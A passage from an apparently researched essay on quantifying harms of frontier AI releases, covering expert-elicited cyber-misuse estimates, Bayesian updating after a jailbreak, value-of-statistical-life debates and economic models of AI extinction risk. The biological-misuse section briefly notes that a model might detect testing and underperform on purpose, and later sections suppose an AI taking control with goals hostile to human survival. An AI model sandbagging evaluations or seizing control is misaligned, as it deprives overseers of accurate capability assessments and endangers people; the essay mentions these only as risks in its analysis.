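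In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of estimates for the average yearly loss. It doesn't give the chance of a very bad year, so a developer whose tolerance caps the probability of a huge attack could not tell from these results whether the cap is met. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare disasters cause most of the damage, and they would model those separately.

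Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required about 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

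With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out the small chance of very high losses and so lowered the average without any real drop in danger.

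In the ransomware scenario with human experts, the estimated risk depended heavily on who gave the estimates. Simulated and human experts differed by less than 6% on average on the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, but the simulated experts' figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. Gaps this large can easily arise when four numbers are multiplied together, because if each is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of sixteen.

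The human experts weren't entirely consistent either. One gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave identical answers for easy and hard tasks. Averaging does not necessarily help, because one high estimate can dominate the result. If eight experts expect $1 billion in losses and a ninth expects $100 billion, the average is $12 billion, although none of them expects that amount.

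Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in the comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most, and in helping experts find exactly where they disagree. They also note that nine narrow scenarios do not add up to the total risk of a release, which a developer would need to compare with its risk tolerance.

Better estimates would require checking predictions against events. One ransomware scenario predicts that attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security firms to notice once AI can solve the hardest tasks in one of the tests. Murray and colleagues also want to record predictions before controlled studies that compare people working with and without AI. But AI models and criminals' habits both change quickly, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise in attacks. The tests also soon become too easy. The December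 2025 study relied partly on Cybench because models were still far from solving all of it, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because the best score had reached about 93%.

### Estimates that change with the evidence

Release decisions continue after launch, so an estimate of expected harm should change as evidence comes in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks for this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as the strength of the safeguards, the skill of the attackers and the damage they do. Each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. When analysts learn the value of one variable, they can use the rules of probability to update the others.

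A three-variable network with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Before release, a developer is 80% sure that its safeguards are strong. It expects $0.5 billion of harm a year if they are strong and $5 billion if they are weak, so the expected harm is $1.4 billion a year. It also estimates a 10% chance that someone will publish a working jailbreak in the first month if the safeguards are strong, and a 60% chance if they are weak.

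If someone then publishes a jailbreak, the developer's confidence that the safeguards are strong should fall from 80% to 40%, and the expected harm should rise to $3.2 billion. If the developer had set its tolerance at $2 billion, it would now have to restrict access. If it had written down only a single figure before launch, it would now have to argue about what the jailbreak meant.

Analysts can also run a network backwards, from an observed attack to its likely causes, or vary one input at a time to see which matters most. Other fields use such networks where data are scarce, for example to study ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses phishing as its example and breaks the threat into measurable variables.

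The paper prefers networks to random simulation because simulation usually needs long historical records. But the two can be combined. Murray and colleagues run their simulations inside a Bayesian network and use expert opinion as its inputs. A network organises guesses and keeps them consistent, but people still have to supply them. The paper suggests weighting each expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of real observations. When there are few real observations, those weights largely determine the answer.

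There is also no set of past AI disasters to check the whole network against, so the paper proposes testing it piece by piece. For instance, analysts could check whether its links match known patterns of attack and whether it would have predicted later incidents. They would have to keep revising the links as well as the numbers. They would also have to be careful with reports from security companies, a main source of data, because a company that sells protection may overstate the threat.

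### Why biological misuse yields no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons, counting deaths and injuries instead of dollars, but stopped before they reached a total. There have been effectively no successful, sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so all three inputs are hypothetical. Researchers can check and correct figures for cyberattacks using catalogues of software flaws, reports of breaches and tests on simulated networks, but there is no comparable record for biology.

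The baseline risk is hard to estimate even without AI. The cyber calculation treats AI as a percentage increase in the existing number of attempts, so if there have been no attempts, the calculated increase is zero. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks does put an upper limit on the risk, but this limit is not very useful. Thirty years without an event would be compatible with a yearly chance of almost 10%, so a developer could not tell from that record whether the true figure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 20,000.

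Existing tests of AI models don't provide enough evidence to calculate the expected harm of a release. A useful test would have to be hard enough that models don't already get top scores, accepted by outside experts, and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues found none that met all three conditions. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found that teams with access to the AI of the time produced attack plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. In later trials by Anthropic, people scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols with the help of one model and 1.97 times as high with its successor, but the model after that seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the differences could be noise. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

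An attack faces practical obstacles that knowledge alone doesn't remove, and while they remain, the overall chance of success stays low even if a model scores high on knowledge questions. Anterola and colleagues think these obstacles are real but weakening as laboratory work becomes more automated, and nobody has measured how fast.

One possible future limit would use expert estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A computer would combine the estimates into a range, and the limit would apply if the 90th percentile of that range passed a preset multiple, such as two. No group of experts has yet produced those estimates in a form that several companies accept. Even if one did, there would be no attacks to check them against. A developer that has to put this risk in a tier must therefore rely on expert judgment, with little prospect of learning whether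 the experts were right.

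## Can a death be given a money value?

After estimating the expected deaths, a developer still has to decide how much to give up to prevent them. A better filter costs money, and a narrower release keeps the model from people who would have used it well. Governments face the same problem when they regulate cars and power stations, and many use the value of a statistical life (VSL).

Suppose a hazard gives each of 100,000 people a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, and each of them would pay $100 to remove it. On average, the hazard kills one of them. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. No one in the group has put a price on a particular person's life or knows whose life the money would save.

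### From wages and surveys to a figure

Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death in two main ways. The first uses wages. Suppose two jobs need the same skills and hours, but one kills 1 more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 gives a value of $10 million per death. Studies compare thousands of workers and estimate how pay rises with the death rate, holding education, experience and industry fixed. The estimates can still be wrong, because dangerous jobs often differ from safe ones in other ways, and the workers who take them may not know the risk, or may mind it less than most people do.

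The second way is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death. Surveys can cover groups that labour markets miss, such as children, but most people handle tiny probabilities badly. Someone who offers $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, and also $100 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, implies a VSL of $10 million in the first case and $1 million in the second.

In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told its analysts to test the effect of valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, or about $26 million. CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) argued that society already puts children first, and pointed to safety caps on medicines and special licensing for daycares. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one figure for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) objects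 that the evidence came from a handful of surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the surveys asked about deaths from illness, not from faulty products. It also objects that the value would halve on a child's eighteenth birthday.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to keep up with prices and real incomes. The commission's withdrawal notice cites a lower median of about $7 million from reviews of American market data.

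The spread can change a decision. For example, if a safeguard costs $60 million a year and cuts a model's expected deaths from 5 to 2, each death avoided costs $20 million. The safeguard is worth its cost if a life is valued at $26 million, but not at $14.2 million.

### The prices inside harm triggers

AI rules also contain figures that look like prices. California and New York define catastrophic risk partly by a trigger that Anterola and colleagues summarise as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, about 1.4 times the Department of Transportation's figure. Because the trigger also counts serious injuries, this calculation gives an injury the same value as a death.

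OpenAI has two documents with two different pairs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy on the gravest risks, counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Taking the round numbers at the bottom of each range, $100 billion and 1,000 people, gives $100 million per person. The wording is loose enough to allow much else: $200 billion against 9,000 people is about $22 million each, and $900 billion against 2,000 is $450 million. (OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it on 1 September.)

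OpenAI says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because they serve different purposes, so it would be odd to conclude that it values a life at $20 million in one and at five times that in the other. An event that causes both deaths and property damage is a better test of whether such pairs are exchange rates. Suppose an attack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At $20 million per death, the property loss is equivalent to 45 deaths, so the attack counts as 85 deaths and is far over the threshold. Under the trigger as written, it is below the threshold because neither the deaths nor the property loss reaches its own limit.

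The drafters have said that each harm is bad enough to trigger the rule, without implying that the two are equally bad. Still, the rule treats an attack that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody the same as one that kills 51 people. That hardly matters if the rule requires a report to a regulator, but if it bans release, someone should defend the ratio of dollars to deaths.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues avoid the ratio by using only the 50-person part of the trigger. They explain that converting deaths into dollars would add another number for people to dispute.

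### The dispute over willingness to pay

In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue against pricing lives, partly because officials take a value measured for a small risk and treat it as the value of a life. Someone who accepts $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death has not agreed to accept $1 million for a 1-in-10 chance, and would hardly accept $10 million for certain death.

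Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defends the method in *Valuing Life* (2014). He agrees that the figure prices risks and not lives, but argues that regulators mostly deal with small risks, so a price for small risks is what they need. This argument also applies fairly well to AI, because a release that adds 50 expected deaths a year worldwide raises the average person's annual risk by about 1 in 160 million, far less than the risks in wage studies.

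A value per death estimated from wages applies less well when the deaths would come all at once. A 1 in 200,000 chance of killing 10 million people also adds 50 expected deaths, and at $14.2 million each the price is $710 million, whether the deaths are scattered or simultaneous. Workers mostly die on the job one or a few at a time, so their wages don't show how much worse people think a catastrophe is than the same number of scattered deaths.

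Ackerman and Heinzerling also object that workers choose their jobs, at least in some sense, while people who breathe a factory's smoke do not choose it. Sunstein would handle this by letting the value vary with the kind of risk. If people dread an imposed risk more than a chosen one, regulators can measure the difference with surveys and use a higher figure.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had already argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that the problem is more basic than the size of the number. A parent who takes a dangerous job to feed a family is meeting an obligation, and the extra pay doesn't show what that parent thinks a life is worth. People also care about who exposes them to a risk and on what terms. They may accept a danger from vaccine research that their government approved but resent an equal danger from a product that writes advertisements. Anderson seems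 right about wages, but a regulator who agrees still has to decide whether to require the $60 million safeguard.

Estimates also vary with income. Poor people pay less to avoid a risk because they have less money, and the commission's notice lists income among the main reasons that estimates differ. If the value of a life fell in proportion to income, 50 deaths in a country where incomes are a tenth of American incomes would count for $71 million instead of $710 million. Because frontier models can do harm anywhere, a developer could then lower the estimated harm of a release by shifting the danger to poorer countries.

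Within the United States, American agencies avoid valuing poor people's lives less by using one figure for rich and poor. Sunstein's defence of willingness to pay is strongest where the people protected also bear the cost, since a rule that makes a poor family pay $300 for protection it values at $100 leaves that family worse off. He treats cases in which somebody else pays as harder. AI releases usually fall into this second group, because the developer and its customers pay for most safeguards, and many of the people at risk are neither. In those cases, the main reason for valuing poor people's lives less does not apply.

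The objection about consent is the hardest of these to answer. Willingness to pay measures what people would give to remove a danger they already face. If they have a right not to be exposed to it, the relevant measure is how much they would demand to accept it, which studies usually find is a good deal more. And no one who uses a VSL pays the money to the people at risk. No society could ask every stranger before it let someone drive a car or run a power station, so each person cannot have a veto. But that does not entitle the developer to choose the figure. When individual consent is impossible, the usual substitute is a decision by an accountable government, which is one more argument for Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators should set the limits.

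### Ranking options that share no unit

Many people reject all of these calculations because they think lives and money have no common measure. They may well be right, but that would not by itself show that the two can't be compared. In her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang calls values incommensurable if no single unit measures both, and options incomparable if nobody can truly say that one is better than the other or that they are equally good.

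Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), uses "incommensurable" for Chang's second idea, which causes some confusion, but he gives a useful test for it. Suppose you think that neither law nor music would be the better career for you. Now add $1,000 a year to the lawyer's salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would make law the better choice, so if you still can't say that law is better, they were not equal.

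Two things can be ranked without a common unit. Chang points out that a great composer is more creative than a terrible painter, although no unit measures creativity in both arts. Similarly, a release that adds a hundred expected deaths to make advertisements slightly wittier is worse than no release, whatever a life is worth in dollars.

A release decision needs only a ranking, since the developer has to choose one of a few options and need not say by how much it is the best. With invented numbers:

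| Option | Expected deaths per year | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 40 | $3.0 billion |
| Public access with classifiers | 4 | $3.2 billion |
| Trusted access | 1 | $1.0 billion |

Public access beats open weights on both counts, so the developer can reject open weights without pricing anything. Compared with trusted access, public access brings 3 more deaths and $2.2 billion more in benefits, or about $733 million for each extra death. Anyone who accepts some money value for a life below that will prefer public access, and it makes no difference whether the value is $7 million or $26 million. (Someone who thinks no benefit of this kind can justify a death will prefer trusted access, again without a price.)

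If trusted access brought in $3.15 billion instead, the advantage of public access would shrink to $50 million, or about $17 million per extra death. Public access would still win at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, but trusted access would win at $20 million, so the ranking depends on the disputed value of a life. Calculating the break-even value first can often avoid that dispute, because the whole plausible range often lies on one side of it.

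The developer must rank whole releases, each with its own chances of harm. Everyone agrees that no deaths are better than some, but this doesn't tell the developer how large a chance of deaths to accept.

Some releases may also be impossible to rank. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) considers how automated systems and rule-bound bureaucracies with conflicting goals should make decisions about people's lives. Eckersley distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being torn between them, and would let a system record that it cannot compare the two instead of forcing them onto one scale. The system could then do nothing, ask a human, pick at random, treat the options as equally good, or search for another option that is clearly better, though Eckersley finds none of these ideal. A developer torn between public and trusted access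 has a somewhat easier choice, because it can begin with trusted access and widen it later.

### Why the comparison itself causes offence

Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react to such comparisons in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. Other participants read about a tragic trade-off, in which the administrator could save only one of two sick children. The researchers also varied what the administrator chose and whether the administrator decided quickly or after long and difficult thought.

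Participants thought better of an administrator who agonised over which of two children to save, but worse of one who agonised over choosing between a child and money, even if the administrator finally saved the child. Reading about the taboo trade-off also made participants more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, as if they needed to cleanse themselves morally. Tetlock later reported that opposition to trading lives for money weakens when officials describe the choice in vaguer terms.

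These are reactions to short stories about strangers, and outrage doesn't show that a comparison is wrong. On Raz's more sympathetic reading, refusing even to consider a price can be part of valuing something. A person who would name a price for giving up a friend is a poor friend. But an official who divides a safety budget among strangers doesn't have that kind of relationship with them, and somebody will be worse protected if the official refuses to compare.

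The findings suggest that developers have an incentive to avoid careful written deliberation about lives and costs. Regulators should want to see such deliberation, but it may be what the public punishes most. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of valuing risks to life, found something similar in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement, and using a higher value of life did not reduce the punishment.

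### Does refusing a price only hide it?

Defenders of the value of a statistical life (VSL) often say that every safety decision prices lives anyway, so refusing to state the price only hides it. A recent decision by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a test of this claim. In a January 2026 analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, the agency announced that it would stop putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, arguing that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision (EPA, 2026). The value of a life was only one of the uncertainties it listed, along with how pollution spreads and how it affects health at low concentrations.

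The agency still estimated that the rule would save industry between about $34 million and $87 million over eight years, but it gave the change in nitrogen oxides only in tons. A spokesperson insisted that declining to monetise a health effect is different from declining to value it (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026), and the agency says it will resume monetising such effects once it has better models. Critics, including the Stanford economist Marshall Burke, replied that lives now count for nothing (Lubin, *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*). Viscusi warned that abandoning monetary values for health effects would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental rules (Carrier Management, 2026).

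The critics are right about decisions made by adding up dollars, because leaving a harm blank has the same effect as entering zero. But Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* explains that the Clean Air Act tells the agency to set pollution limits without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. Such a limit can protect people even when no one has put a dollar value on their health. A developer that weighs its expected revenue against its expected dollar losses, and mentions deaths in a footnote, is making the kind of decision the critics object to. Setting a separate cap on expected deaths would be closer to the Clean Air Act's approach.

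Even a cap on deaths implies a price per life. If a developer declines to spend $60 million on a safeguard that would let it lower its cap by 3 deaths a year, the implied value of a life is less than $20 million. But this figure is weak evidence of what the developer believes. The developer may doubt that the safeguard works, be obeying a law, or never have calculated a price per life. Its other decisions will probably imply quite different prices.

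Those differences are useful to know. Suppose a developer spends $50 million per expected death avoided on screening for biological misuse but rejects a safeguard against attacks on hospitals that would cost $2 million per expected death avoided. Unless it has another reason for the gap, it could save more lives with the same budget. This comparison doesn't require deciding what a life is worth. Developers could publish the cost per expected death avoided for each safeguard they adopt or reject, where the estimates of harm are good enough. Few will volunteer to go first, given how people react to such figures, so a regulator would probably have to require them from every developer at once.

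## What if the harm is permanent, unbounded or has no unit?

The simplest way to price the death of everyone is to multiply the value of a statistical life by the number of people alive. At $5 million a life and 8 billion people, the loss is $40 quadrillion, which is more than three centuries of the world's economic output. Nobody could pay that, but a one-in-a-million risk of it is priced at $40 billion, or $5 for each person on Earth.

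| Chance of extinction | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $40 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $40 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | $40,000 |

A release that would bring $3 billion in benefits passes if its chance of causing extinction is below about 1 in 13 million. But nobody can reliably tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion for an event that has never happened, so the decision depends on which of the two figures the assessor happens to choose.

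The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, multiplies $129,000, an estimate of the value of one year of life, by 6 billion people and by the 5 billion years before the Sun makes the planet too hot for life. The result is $3.87 × 10²⁴, about 130 million times Johnson's figure for the people alive at the time. This values a year of life in the far future the same as a year now. Discounted at 3% a year, the same life-years are worth only about $2.6 × 10¹⁶, slightly less than the figure for the people alive at the time.

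Cost-benefit analysis usually assumes that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Johnson finds a parallel in American accident law, which may compensate bereaved relatives and suffering before death, but not death itself. By that standard, the damages for a sudden end of the world would be zero, because no relatives would survive and nobody would suffer beforehand.

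### The collider debate

Physicists and lawyers argued about these sums in the case of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine on Long Island that smashes gold nuclei together. Around 1999, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, as well as evidence from the Moon, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the chance of catastrophe over the machine's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound safe.

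Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, took the bound, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, and multiplied it by 6 billion people to get 120 expected deaths. The head of a European safety panel called that multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill exactly 120 people. If society is at all averse to very large losses, the small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Kent stresses that the bound is a ceiling and that the true risk may well be zero, but objects to treating the ceiling alone as reassurance.

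Kent then looked for a consistent limit. British radiation rules allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that might kill about five people. Applied to the whole population, the same standard would limit extinction risk to well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future lives count. Some people involved in the collider decisions preferred a less strict "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone eventually dies of something.

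Kent's limits may be consistent, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that an activity meets them, because the chance that the experts have made a mistake is far larger than 10⁻¹⁵. Some of the experts in this case did make one. Another group's first draft said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and the group withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. AI developers are in a worse position than the physicists because they have no established theory that rules out catastrophe and no natural experiment that has run for billions of years.

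Richard Posner, an American judge, tried ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, reviews the book in which Posner applied one simple framework to asteroids, colliders, climate change and bioterrorism. For the collider, Posner assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year for ten years. Johnson reran the calculation with slightly different guesses:

| | Posner | Johnson's rerun |
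|---|---|---|
| Research benefits | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Building and running costs | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Value per life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Expected loss from extinction | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

(Johnson seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future lives. With it, the rerun gives about +$0.95 billion.) The higher benefit alone reverses the result, and Posner had admitted that the original benefit figure was arbitrary.

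Posner's value per life matters even more. Wage studies suggested about $5 million, but Posner conjectured that people would demand almost nothing for bearing a tiny risk, and cut the figure to $50,000. At $5 million, the expected loss would have been $50 billion, more than any plausible benefit from the research. Johnson objects that a person killed by an unlikely accident is just as dead as one killed by a likely one. That seems right, and Posner's discount would also let a developer make the expected loss from a danger look smaller by dividing the danger into many tiny risks.

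Johnson concludes that courts should examine the people behind a safety estimate and ask whether their theory could be defective, their work careless or their judgment biased. A regulator could ask the same questions about a developer's estimate.

### When expected loss has no finite value

Some people would say that the end of humanity is an infinite loss. Johnson applies this view to a physicists' report that found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes at a later collider. The expected loss is zero if that phrase means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion.

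The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in work on climate change, that the calculation can break down even if every possible loss is finite. For example, a list of possible losses might start with a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 billion, and continue in the same way forever. Each entry adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the entries would add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total would settle at about $11 million. Statisticians say that the first list has a "fat tail".

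Weitzman expected fat tails because people have only a limited record from which to estimate how much outcomes can vary, and that record can't rule out much wilder variation than it contains. Allowing for that possibility puts more probability on the extremes. Weitzman then added a common assumption about welfare, that losing a dollar hurts people more the poorer they are, and that this hurt grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With both assumptions, the amount society should give up now to protect against the worst outcomes becomes infinite, and cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". An analyst can avoid this result by capping the worst loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which is the number people know least about.

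William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people's aversion to ruin has no limit, and society cannot learn and act in time. If their aversion had no limit, people would pay almost anything to remove the smallest chance of ruin, and they don't do that for asteroids. A society that sees a danger growing can also change course before the worst happens, though that is much harder if the danger comes from open weights.

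### Economic models of extinction from AI

Economists who model extinction from AI avoid infinite losses by giving death a fixed value, usually zero, on the same scale as the well-being of the living. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs, and asks how long society should let it run.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, which would increase consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If well-being instead levels off towards a ceiling (a risk aversion of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Jones says the 1% yearly risk is made up, and with log utility a yearly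 risk of 2% would mean never starting.

Longer lives change the result more than greater wealth does. In a second version, the risk comes all at once, and society should accept up to 4.9% if its risk aversion is 2. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1%, because people would already be near the most wellbeing that consumption can provide. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does.

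Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with a world in which AI takes control. Growth then jumps to 30%, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once. With future well-being discounted at 3% a year, the largest risk worth taking falls extremely fast as risk aversion rises:

| Risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk, as published | Same formula, with a year of life worth six years' consumption |
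|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The right-hand column shows the results recalculated with Jones's value for a year of life, which matches the values American agencies use. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and their results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, a number that looks more like an annual income in dollars. At a risk aversion of 1.5, that level of consumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Most of the apparent precision of "0.28%" therefore comes from the choice of units.

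None of these numbers can serve as a limit for a single release, because the models describe one choice by all of humanity and give no way to divide a total of, say, 5% among hundreds of releases by competing companies. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like these assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without modeling what incentives it would have. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the real decision, and that their careers suggest unusually little aversion to existential risk.

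The models may be more useful for deciding how much to spend on safety. Stanford GSB (2026) reports Jones's basic argument that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. That figure counts only people alive now, and including one future generation raises it to 29.5%.

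Jones then drew the inputs at random 10 million times. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, but the best amount was zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner find an even greater willingness to pay. With log utility, society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For a 1% immediate chance and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the share ranges from 12% to 98%, depending on the growth and discount rates.

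Society could not apply this method to each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when there are several possible catastrophes. If separate analyses justified spending 40% of income on each of AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the total would be 120% of income.

### Harms that only have an order

Damage to trust, rights or democratic institutions has no agreed unit, and neither does the concentration of power in a few hands. Assessors can still say that some outcomes are worse than others, and one way to do this is to describe a scenario for each level of severity, as the Oxford memo suggests. A scale for harm to elections might look like this (the scenarios are invented):

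| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | False stories about voting spread in one district, and officials correct them before polling day. |
| 2 | False instructions keep many people in a region from voting, and a court orders a new election. |
| 3 | A large part of the country rejects a national result for years, though courts and parliament keep working. |
| 4 | A small group uses AI to hold on to power, and no lawful way to remove it remains. |

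The levels are ranked by how hard the damage is to correct, which is easier to judge than an amount of "democracy lost". Forecasters can also assign probabilities to concrete descriptions. The main weakness is that some harms have no clear beginning. Growiec and Prettner include the slow loss of human agency and social ties among their routes to catastrophe. A society could drift from level 1 to level 3 without any single event that assessors could blame on one model.

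Another approach ranks harms using records of past incidents. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that needs only the order of severity, not exact amounts. Applied to labelled AI incidents, the measure ranked political and physical harms as the highest priorities. This can help a regulator decide where to look first. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because incident records contain few examples of the worst outcomes and a ranking doesn't set an acceptable level for any harm.

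People who have ranked harms are often tempted to calculate with the ranks. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of level 2 harm, and option B has a 20% chance of level 4 harm. An assessor multiplies each level by its probability:

| Numbers given to the four levels | Option A | Option B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | A |
| 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | B |

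Both sets of numbers put the levels in the same order, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either set, yet they lead to opposite decisions. Adding harms fails too, because two level 2 harms equal one level 4 harm with the first set but come to less than half of one with the second.

Some comparisons need only the order of the harm levels. If option C has a 10% chance of reaching level 2 or worse and a 1% chance of reaching level 4, while D's chances are higher at every level, then C is safer whatever numbers anyone gives the levels. A developer can also cap the probability of harm at each level, such as no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of level 3 or worse, without multiplying probabilities by ranks.

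Multi-criteria scoring goes further and combines different harms into one total. In 2010, David Nutt and colleagues had experts score 20 drugs in Britain on 16 criteria, from deaths to damage to communities, and weight the criteria by importance. Alcohol had the highest harm score, 72 out of 100, compared with 55 for heroin. A panel could score release options in the same way, and people could see and dispute its weights. But the weights determine how much of one outcome offsets another. If deaths and economic benefits are both on the list, the panel has put a price on a life. A large enough benefit can also cancel out a loss of rights unless the panel adds a veto.

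### What happens to harms that nobody counts

Leaving these harms out favours models whose damage is hard to measure. Suppose one model would add $50 million of expected fraud a year. A second would add only $10 million, but it is unusually good at political persuasion and brings a 1 in 500 chance of level 3 harm to an election. In dollars alone, the second looks safer by $40 million. Dividing $40 million by 1/500 gives $20 billion, so choosing the second model makes sense only if a national election whose result much of the country rejects for years is less bad than losing $20 billion. People can discuss that comparison without agreeing on a price for democracy, but only if the assessment mentions elections.

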